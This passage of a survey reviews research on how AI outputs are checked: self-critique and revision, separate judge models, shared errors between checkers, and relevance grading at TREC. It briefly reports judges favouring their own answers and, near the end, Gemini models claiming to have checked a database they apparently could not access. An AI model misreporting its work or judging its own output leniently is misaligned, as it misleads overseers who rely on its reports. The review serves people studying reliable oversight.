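To check whether evaluators were just accepting bad critiques, the researchers also had writers plant a flaw in some summaries. Evaluators found the planted flaws 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The writers judged 73% of the flaws listed without help to be valid, and 71% of those listed with it. The extra flaws found with help were therefore mostly real, although many were minor and most concerned missing content. Evaluators agreed only about 75% of the time when they compared two summaries or two critiques, so the criterion was far from clear.

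The study also compared three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating (scoring an answer for flaws), and critiquing. To put them on one scale, the researchers drew two answers to each question and kept the one with the better score or the less serious critique. A person or program judged whether each critique was valid. The researchers then measured how much better the chosen answer was than a single random one.

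Choosing an answer by score or by critique usually beat choosing one at random, so the models had some ability to check themselves. Scores worked better for summaries and logic puzzles, while critiques worked better for addition and reading-comprehension questions. Larger models did not clearly close the gap between scoring and critiquing.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) takes the result for summaries as a sign that models know about problems that they can't or don't describe. It also suggests that the model may instead have recognised the style of a writer whose summaries tended to have flaws, without identifying any flaw in the summary at hand. Critiques had an advantage, because someone rejected the invalid ones but nobody corrected the scores.

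Critiques also helped the larger models revise their summaries, but did not help the small models. Generating several new summaries and keeping the highest-scoring one worked about as well for about the same amount of computing. Asking for several direct revisions without critiques seemed to work better than either method.

### Asking separate questions

A model that rereads its own draft may simply repeat the draft's mistakes. Chain-of-verification is meant to prevent this, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* lists it among the safeguards for medical use. The model writes a draft, turns its claims into questions, answers them and then corrects the draft. In the strictest version, it answers each question without seeing the draft. For the sentence "The factory opened in 1962 and employed 400 people", it would answer "When did the factory open?" and "How many people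 did it employ?" separately.

Asking a model directly about a fact in its output tests whether it gives the same fact again. This can catch a detail that the model made up to complete a sentence, but if the model learned the wrong year, it will give the wrong year again. Questions work better when the model can consult a document, as in factored verification by the research company Elicit (see "Checking summaries").

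### Does revising without help work?

After early enthusiasm for self-correction, several studies in 2023 and 2024 reported negative results, which *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews. Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Tyen and colleagues found that models were poor at locating a mistake but could correct it when given its location. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that such findings apply to particular models, prompts and tasks, and don't prove that models can never correct themselves.

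Zhang's own results support that caution. The study covers 29 open-weight models, including several reasoning models, and three tests: yes-or-no questions about a passage, school mathematics problems, and questions about cause and correlation. Each model answered and then revised its answer with no new information. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. The drops were most common on the yes-or-no questions, where accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases.

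The net change depends on how many wrong answers the model fixes and how many correct ones it spoils:

| Model and test | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mathematics | 130 of 270 (48.1%) | 44 of 1,049 (4.2%) | +6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no questions | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | −1.1 points |

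The two Llama models fixed the same share of their wrong answers, and the smaller one spoiled a much larger share of its correct answers. It still gained far more, because it had few correct answers to spoil. Zhang writes this as

Change = (1 − A) × R − A × H

where A is the initial accuracy, R is the share of wrong answers that the model fixes and H is the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change is zero when A = R / (R + H). For Llama-3.1-70B this is 87%, and the model started at 89%. If R and H stayed the same, a model that started at 60% would gain about 11 points. Improving the generator can therefore turn a helpful revision step into a harmful one, much as it lowers the precision of a checker's flags.

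The large gain in the table calls for some caution because Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% on the mathematics test, far below what it usually scores on these problems. Part of the gain may have come from the second pass fixing problems caused by the first prompt or its answer format. Zhang also left out the leading commercial models, and at least one model's long reasoning often hit a length limit.

Prompt wording also affected accuracy. On the yes-or-no questions, Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same initial answers. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, and stronger encouragement to change the answer led models to replace correct answers more often than they fixed wrong ones.

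A developer can try to revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained a program to decide from the model's first response whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while selective revision raised it to 86%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the cause-and-correlation questions, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, but the program left the answers alone and missed the whole gain. These figures are tentative because Zhang couldn't confirm that every such program was tested on fresh examples.

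### People and models revising the same answers

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same chance to revise their answers. The five main models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One task with a clear criterion was to choose which of four explanations led to a given answer to a mathematics problem. A more subjective task was to read a film review and guess its rating from 1 to 10.

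On the mathematics task, revision changed the models' accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points, while people improved from 83% to 88%. On film ratings, the models' squared error rose by 5% to 29%, while people's fell by 18%. Two newer models had similar results on the mathematics task, with accuracy falling from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2.

People had more room than the models to improve on the film ratings. Even after revising, the average person had a larger error than four of the five models had before revising. The prompt also caused part of the models' decline, because it asked them to agree or disagree with an earlier answer. When Tao and colleagues told the models to change an answer only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less and the decline shrank but didn't disappear.

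The only improvement was on a third task, about the order of events, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% after revising and 53.0% when it simply answered again. The paper states that no model improved significantly, but its own statistical test shows that this gain was unlikely to be due to chance.

On the mathematics task, the models revised wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones, but they often replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one. A developer could therefore treat an attempted revision as a sign that the answer may be wrong, and send the answer to a person instead of accepting the revision. This would work poorly for the film ratings, where the models revised bad guesses at most 1.6 times as often as good ones.

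Telling a model that an answer is wrong is not always enough for it to correct the answer. Tao and colleagues also told the models which mathematics answers were wrong, and the models corrected between 17% and 41% of them. Guessing among the three remaining options would have corrected 33%.

One study concludes that revision can't reduce a model's uncertainty without outside information. But people in the study worked from the same material and did improve, which that explanation doesn't easily account for. Revision can help if it makes better use of the available information.

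In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence against a general limit. They trained small models both to solve mathematics problems and to check the solutions, using the models' own majority votes in place of an answer key. On a standard mathematics test, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in judging its own solutions rose from 54% to 87%. Revision lowered a small Llama model's average score from 22.8% to 22.0% before training, but raised it from 33.2% to 35.3% after training. The Llama model got no better, however, at checking its answers to science questions, which it hadn't trained on. "Checking facts and retrieved documents" covers a similar attempt at self-improvement on trivia.

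### Checking the same answer more times

If one self-check is unreliable, a developer might average the scores from many. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics, programming and puzzles in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*. Two models each wrote 128 solutions to every problem, scored each solution repeatedly and chose the one with the highest average score.

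For each pair of one wrong and one correct solution, let p be the chance that the wrong one scores at least as high. The researchers split this error into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part, p², is the squared bias, which measures how far the checker systematically favours the wrong solution. The second is the variance, which measures how much its ranking changes between attempts. More scoring pushes p towards 0 if the correct solution has the higher average score, but towards 1 if the wrong solution does, making the checker more consistently wrong.

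Both parts of the error fell at first, but the bias soon levelled off and made up 66% to 87% of the error after 20 rounds. On average, the models' choices were correct 14.3 percentage points less often than a perfect checker's would have been. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the same problem. It wrote eight solutions to each of a set of computer tasks, and its choices levelled off 9 points below the best possible result.

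The model's scores depended heavily on whether it judged a solution alone or alongside others. One problem asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. A solution wrongly assumed that all three were greater than 1 and got 576 instead of 1/576. When the model judged this solution alone, it scored it 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 attempts. When three other randomly chosen solutions were included, it scored the same solution 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 attempts. In the attempt that the researchers describe in detail, one of the other solutions had the correct answer, and the contrast led the model to find the faulty assumption.

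Group scoring also takes fewer model calls. Scoring 128 solutions three times takes 384 calls one at a time and 96 in groups of four. Across the mathematics problems and puzzles, group scoring raised the best accuracy by 2 to 7 points over the next best method. A developer with only one output to check could generate a few alternatives and have the model compare them, which may expose an assumption that the model accepts when it checks the output alone. This won't help if every alternative contains the same mistake.

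Using a different model as the checker reduced the bias further. The ranking error fell from 0.17 to 0.07 when GPT-OSS-20B judged mathematics solutions by the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. GPT-OSS-20B is more capable, so the gain doesn't come only from using a different model. Different models can still share errors (see "Having a separate model check the output").

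## Having a separate model check the output

A separate checker can catch errors that the generator would make every time, as long as the checker doesn't make the same errors. Developers use two main kinds. A trained discriminator is a model trained specifically to score outputs. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions for judging them.

### Trained discriminators and prompted judges

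One common discriminator scores whether a claim follows from a document. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) trained one with 770 million parameters, which is small for a language model. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and a claim passes if it scores above a threshold, normally 0.5. If there are several documents, the model scores the claim against each one, and the highest score counts. A claim that depends on facts from two documents may therefore fail unless the developer combines the documents first.

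Real errors are expensive to label, so Tang and colleagues had GPT models create most of the new training examples. Suppose the claim is "The factory opened in 1962 and employed 400 people":

1. A model splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination, such as "The factory opened in the same year as the railway station" and "The station opened in 1962".
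3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. If a further check confirms that the fact no longer follows, this version becomes an example of an unsupported claim.

A second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, and the researchers delete sentences from the passage to find which deletions leave the summary unsupported. With both methods, the documents that support a claim are nearly identical to those that don't, so the discriminator can't succeed just by matching topics.

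Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Their balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 74.7% and 75.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct outputs that pass, so guessing scores 50%. ("Checking summaries" covers the results for summaries.)

The discriminator gives no reasons and applies whatever criterion it learned from its training examples. A developer would have to retrain it to make it reject "fell sharply" for any fall under 10%, but could give a prompted judge the same rule by adding a sentence to its instructions. The judge reads the criterion, the output and any evidence, then writes its reasoning and a verdict. A reviewer can compare that reasoning with the source, although the judge can give a plausible explanation for a wrong verdict.

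### What independence is worth

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of wrong outputs, and a filter releases only what both of them pass. If their misses are independent, 4% of wrong outputs get through. If they miss the same outputs, 20% get through and the second checker catches nothing new. However, independent errors also cause the filter to reject more correct outputs. Two checkers that each flag 5% of correct outputs would together flag almost 10%.

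Most pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With two miss rates of 20%, this comes to 4% plus 16% times ρ.

The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on fixed sets of true and false statements. They used simple classifiers called probes to read each model's judgements from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example above, using models from different families would reduce joint misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. Improving both checkers so that each misses 15% would reduce joint misses more, to 6.8%, even at the higher correlation.

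Mixing model families helped even less. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false statements when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more from testing a particular pair than from knowing that its models come from different families.

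A developer can detect some shared errors without labels by asking two models about opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. This gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because without labels, two models that accept only the false statement look the same as two models that accept only the true one.

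*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Pairs of more accurate models made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company had made the models. Replacing both models with more accurate ones may therefore reduce their errors while making the remaining errors more alike.

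### Preference for familiar output

Checkers may also be lenient towards output like their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested models as judges of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding the models' names didn't prevent this, and the effect was about 8% smaller when the judges could see the names. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that found a similar preference for models from the judge's own family, including one that adjusted for the quality of the answers.

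Some of this apparent favouritism may come from the judge's own factual errors. A model that has wrongly learned that a factory opened in 1964 will write that year and also accept it from any other model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

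Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, which removed writing style as a clue. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Leaving out the labels is an easy precaution, but the medical results suggest it won't be enough when the text itself is familiar. If both models share a false belief, the checker needs a source that contradicts it.

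### Checking across model families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested which pairings of generator and checker work best. The study included 37 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, 21 of which were in the main comparison. The nine sets of problems included Sudoku, competition mathematics, common sense and specialist science. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families.

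The researchers measured a checker's gain:

Gain = share of passed answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a generator gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the checker passes 54 of those and 12 of the wrong ones, 82% of the passed answers are correct, a gain of 22 points. Lu and colleagues designed this measure of gain for systems that keep generating answers until the checker accepts one, but it also works for a filter that drops whatever it flags. It doesn't account for how many correct answers the filter drops, so a checker that passed one correct answer and nothing else would have the highest possible gain.

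Checking helped least when a model checked its own output, somewhat more when the checker was another model from the same family, and most when it was from a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong answers produced by themselves or other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Checkers also missed more errors when the generator's solutions resembled their own.

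The Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they had already done so while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of answers from the two older families.

These averages probably overstate the benefit of changing families, because they don't hold the generator's strength constant. A strong model that checks itself has few errors to remove, because the generator is also strong. When it checks other families, many of the generators are weaker. Gorbett and colleagues' results also suggest a smaller benefit, although their models judged statements that neither had written, so familiar reasoning couldn't have influenced them.

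Checking by a separate model helped most on mathematics and logic problems. It helped less on factual recall, because recognising a correct fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. To check the year a factory opened, for example, looking it up is likely to work better than asking a second model.

### Harder problems and stronger generators

*Variation in Verification* separates the effects of the problem, the generator and the checker. Fifteen models, including GPT-4o, answered 4,444 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judged one another's answers.

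Harder problems led to more false alarms but had no consistent effect on the detection rate. The researchers' examples suggest that one reason for the false alarms is that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a checker that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct solution.

When the generator was stronger, the main effect was that checkers missed more of its errors. Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong mathematics answers but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. The comparison used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the stronger model's errors weren't simply on harder problems. Qwen3-32B is from the same model family as the checker, which may explain part of the drop, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern. In the examples the researchers examined, weak generators' wrong solutions contained contradictions, while strong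 generators' wrong solutions followed consistently from an early mistake.

Stronger checkers helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, checkers' balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o had little advantage as a checker over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Checking could make up for much of the disadvantage of using a smaller, weaker generator. On one group of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the performance gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

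The checkers in this study are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current checkers. But a developer who upgrades the generator should measure the detection rate again, because the checker may catch a smaller share of the errors the new generator still makes.

### Solving a problem and checking a solution

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that models are often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same problems. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. Models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in otherwise correct solutions. They judged more accurately when given explicit grading criteria.

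A model can still help as a filter even if it checks answers less accurately than it solves problems. The ICLR paper compares a model's accuracy at checking with its accuracy at solving, whereas Lu and colleagues compare answers that passed a check with unfiltered answers. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems but correctly judges only 80% of right solutions and 80% of wrong ones. It checks 100 answers from a generator that is right 60% of the time. It passes 48 of the 60 correct answers and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, which raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 86%.

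That is much better than 60%, but the developer could have reached 90% without dropping any questions by having the checker answer them. A separate checker makes more sense if it is much cheaper to run than a stronger generator, or if it has evidence that the generator lacked.

How well a model checks a solution also depends on whether it has to judge the final answer or the reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) asked models to grade mathematics solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Some frontier models scored as low as 48%, even though they could solve the problems almost perfectly. The models often worked out the answer themselves and checked whether the solution matched it. People were only 6% worse at grading than at solving.

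That shortcut works in Lu and colleagues' tests, where only the final answer counts. It would work badly for references, because a true claim can still lack support.

The scoring method can also affect how well a checker works. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) report leading results in coding, robotics and medicine from a checker that uses finer scores, repeats its evaluations and splits the criterion into parts. Repetition alone is unlikely to explain these results, since Buvanesh and colleagues found that repeating evaluations soon stops reducing a checker's bias.

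### What the checker has to see

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which someone asked an assistant the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

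The researchers repeated this comparison on 1,100 claims that people had already labelled. Three judges had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source document and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the least accurate judge with the source beat the most accurate one without it by about 19 percentage points.

Many developers already have a correct reference answer for each test question and might give the judge that instead. Whether this helped depended on the task:

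| What the judge saw besides the output | News summaries, balanced accuracy | Single-answer questions, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Reference answer only | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Source only | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| Source and reference answer | 61.8% | 90.3% |

A faithful summary may include a point that the reference summary leaves out, and the judge then tends to flag that point as unsupported. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the source, and 70% when it also had the reference summary. This problem doesn't arise when a question has only one correct answer.

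Giving the judge the wrong document can also be worse than giving it none. In another test, the judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer with an unrelated source, compared with 12.4 without a source and 7.5 with the right one. The whole source wasn't necessary, however. With only the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, the judge still found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% for the full source, though false alarms rose slightly.

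Missing information does more damage if the generator revises its work on the judge's advice. In a test of following instructions, outputs met 84% of the requirements before revision, but only 70% after advice from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions. The figure rose to 88% after advice from a judge that had seen them, and to 87% when the generator was told to revise without advice. Few developers would hide the whole request from a judge, but in a smaller test, hiding only the requirements on format, length and wording still lowered the score by 8 points.

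Kumar and colleagues also tested a small entailment model that compared each claim with the available evidence. On answers based on supplied material, it found about as many errors as the prompted judge and raised fewer false alarms. On a set of summaries, it flagged 92% of the correct ones because it treated paraphrases as unsupported.

Most of the researchers' quantitative predictions failed, and many of the smaller experiments ran only once. The comparison on 1,100 claims is stronger evidence because it used existing human labels and gave similar results for all three judges.

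### When there is no answer key

Most of these findings come from tasks with answer keys. A checker still needs evidence when the criteria are unclear, since it can't judge whether sales "fell sharply" without the sales figures. But the detection rates don't apply to unclear criteria, because they depend on how the developer counts borderline cases. Two checkers that both pass "fell sharply" for a 4% fall may not have made the same error, since the developer might count that wording as acceptable.

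Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied examples on which people often disagree. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another in 1,000 pairs, each of which 100 people had labelled. A model counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of those people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

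where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. Its majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs.

Some of these "errors" were readings that a large minority of people shared. But ambiguity doesn't explain all the overlap, because the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Panels of people appeared about twice as independent, although Kohli's estimate for them doesn't account for any habits that particular annotators share.

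*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found similar overlap between prompted judges and decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on tasks that human raters had scored. Possible causes include overly literal reading, conventions the raters never wrote down and disagreement among the raters, but the data couldn't separate them. The ICLR paper's results suggest that it would help for developers to write down missing conventions. Adding another judge may only add another vote for the same default reading.

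The problem can remain even when the output is code that a program can run. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that checking the work of coding agents has become harder than producing it, because every check is a proxy for what the person wanted. Code can pass all its tests and still do something its user didn't want if nobody wrote a test for that behavior.

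## Checking facts and retrieved documents

Filters rarely get a clearer criterion than whether an output gives the right year for a factory's opening. People with the company's records would rarely disagree about the year. But a checker can still get it wrong if it has no records, uses the wrong ones, or relies on incomplete ones.

### Checking from memory

Suppose a model writes that a factory opened in 1964, and a developer asks the same model whether that is right. The training that led the model to write 1964 also makes that year look plausible when the model checks it. The model could find a mistake in a mathematics problem by redoing a step, but it can't check a date that way.

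Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind the Gap* that such a check adds little accuracy on trivia questions. They measured the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers that pass, which is essentially the gain that Lu and colleagues later used. Each of four models wrote 128 answers to each of 3,610 trivia questions from a public test set, and scored each answer by the probability it gave to the word "Correct". Qwen2-72B, the largest model, was right 41.5% of the time, and keeping only its highest-scoring answers raised this by 0.3 points. None of the four models gained more than 0.8 points. On small sudoku puzzles, where a model can check each row and column, filtering raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models reasoned in writing before judging the puzzles but not before giving these trivia scores. The models also date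 from 2024 and had not been trained to follow instructions.

Newer results seem more encouraging. Davidson and colleagues asked commercial models about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT 5.4 produced the right value 45% of the time, and judged whether a given value was right with a balanced accuracy of 73%. The largest Gemini 3 model scored 65% and 83% on the same two tasks.

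These pairs of numbers aren't on the same scale, since guessing scores 50% on a yes-or-no question and almost nothing on a closing price. The researchers also created the wrong values themselves, for example by changing a basketball score by up to ten points. A self-check instead has to catch the model's own errors, which are the values it already found most plausible.

On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If those rates held for its own answers, a self-check on 100 answers would pass 40 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so 87% of the answers that passed would be right, up from 50% without the check. Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether the rates hold, and the trivia results are a reason to doubt it. The rates are a better guide for claims from somebody else, such as a user who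 half remembers a score.

Davidson and colleagues also trained eight open-weight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, to find out why producing and recognising facts differ. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce it declined faster than their ability to recognise it. Checking from memory therefore helps most with half-learned facts, because a model can't recognise a fact it has barely seen in training and makes few errors on facts it has learned well.

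Models can also keep accepting an answer after the fact has changed. The researchers rewrote the training sentences to give a new answer and trained the models again. The models then produced the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers as correct. Commercial models showed a weaker version of this with the US singles chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from that week's top ten. For the same reason, a checker working from memory could accept the name of a company's previous chief executive.

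Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium did not fix these checks. The model accepted more correct values (90%, up from 82%), but its detection rate fell from 64% to 61%. GPT 5.4 Nano, a cheap model, did much worse. Its balanced accuracy was 39%, which is below chance, and it never declined to judge a value, although it often declined to produce one. Gemini models often wrote that they had checked a database, although the researchers believe that they had no search tool. A developer should therefore read a checker's search log to find out whether it looked something up, rather than rely on what it wrote.

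### Checking with evidence in hand

Here is the factory question again, with 1964 as the generator's answer and 1962 as the true year:

| Step | From memory | With a database |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question and "1964" | The question, "1964" and the company's register of sites |
| Work | The model estimates the probability that 1964 is right, say 0.8 | A program finds the site by name and town and reads the opening year, 1962 |
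| Decision | 0.8 is above the threshold of 0.5, so the answer passes | 1962 and 1964 differ, so the filter flags the answer |
| If the developer wants more certainty | More samples may all say 1964 | A person can open the record |

If there is no register, the filter can search for a passage, such as a company history that says "Building work began in 1960, and the first cars left the line in October 1962." A model then has to choose between the two dates and treat the first cars as marking the opening. A simple program can no longer do this check, but it is still far easier for a model than recalling the year from memory.

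The final comparison can also go wrong. An exact match rejects "October 1962" if the register has "1962". In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) scored answers to questions that require facts from several passages. With their best method, 61.5% of answers matched the reference answer exactly, while a model that compared meanings accepted about 85%. Exact matching causes a smaller problem with numbers. Davidson and colleagues compared their closing prices with other online sources and found a few dozen discrepancies, typically of one cent. A strict comparison would raise a false alarm on each. A developer can avoid most of these false alarms by converting dates and numbers to one format and allowing a small tolerance.

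Giving a model the retrieved passages doesn't make its self-check reliable either. In the SAFE experiments, the generator had ten passages for each question, some of them irrelevant, and reasoned in steps that each linked two things, such as a film and its director. When the generator checked its own steps against the passages, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. A separate 8-billion-parameter checker, trained to find unsupported steps and suggest corrections, raised accuracy by 8.8 points. Its training examples came from the same three question sets as the test, so the gain on a developer's own documents could be smaller.

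### Choosing relevant documents

A search usually returns many documents, and the filter must pick out the ones relevant to the question. The longest-running research on this comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US standards agency NIST evaluates search systems every year. Human assessors, some of them retired intelligence analysts, grade the documents each system finds, and the grades determine the system's score.

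This work is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to use language models for it. *UMBRELA* (2024) introduced an open-source copy of the model-based assessor that Microsoft built for Bing. It grades how well a passage answers a query, from 0 to 3. Grade 1 means that the passage seems related but contains no part of an answer, and grades 2 and 3 require at least a partial answer. A fact filter should require at least a 2, because an article about the factory's architecture is related but can't confirm when the factory opened.

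Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, ran UMBRELA alongside NIST's assessors at TREC 2024, with GPT-4o as the model. They compared how the two sets of grades ranked 77 entries from 19 teams, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

When scores based on the top 20 results were averaged over 27 queries, tau was 0.89, so people and UMBRELA ordered about 94% of pairs the same way. On single queries, tau averaged only 0.55, which corresponds to agreement on about 78% of pairs.

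UMBRELA was also more lenient than the assessors. On average, assessors rejected 172 of about 330 passages per query as irrelevant, while UMBRELA rejected 108. For a query about how to dispose of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave top marks to a document about recycling batteries and light bulbs, which the assessor considered irrelevant. Assessors made mistakes too. One gave top marks to a document about people of Eastern European heritage for a query about cancer rates on "the east coast", which the researchers took to mean the United States.

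The researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace people when ranking systems. Ian Soboroff of NIST, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier argued against fully automatic assessment. Clarke and Dietz also objected in a 2024 critique, *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) recounts another objection, that models miss fine distinctions of relevance that people notice.

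The next year's results partly support both sides. TREC 2025 used longer requests, which the organisers had split into sub-topics, and graded documents from 0 to 4, mainly by how many sub-topics they covered. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report that rankings from model grades again closely followed those from human grades. On individual documents, however, the best automatic judge gave the same grade as the assessor only 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. Two other entries matched the assessor 32% of the time, with a kappa of about zero, which is no better than chance.

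### How often people agree about relevance

People don't do much better than a kappa of 0.21 when they judge relevance. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight researchers regrade passages from TREC 2019, with two researchers on each query. On the original four-grade scale, their kappa was 0.11 to 0.19 with the TREC assessor and 0.19 to 0.27 with each other. Reducing the grades to relevant or not relevant raised kappa to about 0.3 with the TREC assessor and 0.34 to 0.47 with each other.

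The queries were short and came with no explanation, which probably lowered agreement. For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", both annotators wanted the distance from the airport to the city, but they disagreed about passages that said only that the airport was near Paris. Longer descriptions don't remove the problem. *Implications of Inter-Rater Agreement on a Student Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2010) summarises an older study by Ellen Voorhees in which two TREC assessors typically agreed on fewer than half of the documents that either of them called relevant. On one topic, two assessors had no relevant document in common.

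Despite this disagreement, replacing one person's grades with another's barely changed the ranking of systems in Parry and colleagues' study, where tau was about 0.9. UMBRELA's tau of 0.89 is therefore about as good as a second person's, although the queries were different. Rankings are stable because they average over dozens of queries, which cancels out many individual disagreements. A filter judges one document at a time, so disagreements don't cancel out. The high correlations at TREC are therefore good evidence for using a model to compare two search engines, but weak evidence for letting it discard a particular document.

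A fact filter can avoid much of this disagreement by using a narrower question. "Does this passage say whether the airport is inside the city limits?" has far fewer reasonable answers than "Is this passage relevant to the airport query?" *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports that models also judge relevance better when told explicitly what the searcher needs.

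### Is the document still in force?

A relevant passage can give a clear answer that is no longer correct. If someone asks for a factory's latest inspection report, last year's report will look correct unless the checker has information that a newer one exists. Contracts, regulations and technical standards have the same problem, and developers often handle this by giving the checker a record of which documents have replaced which.

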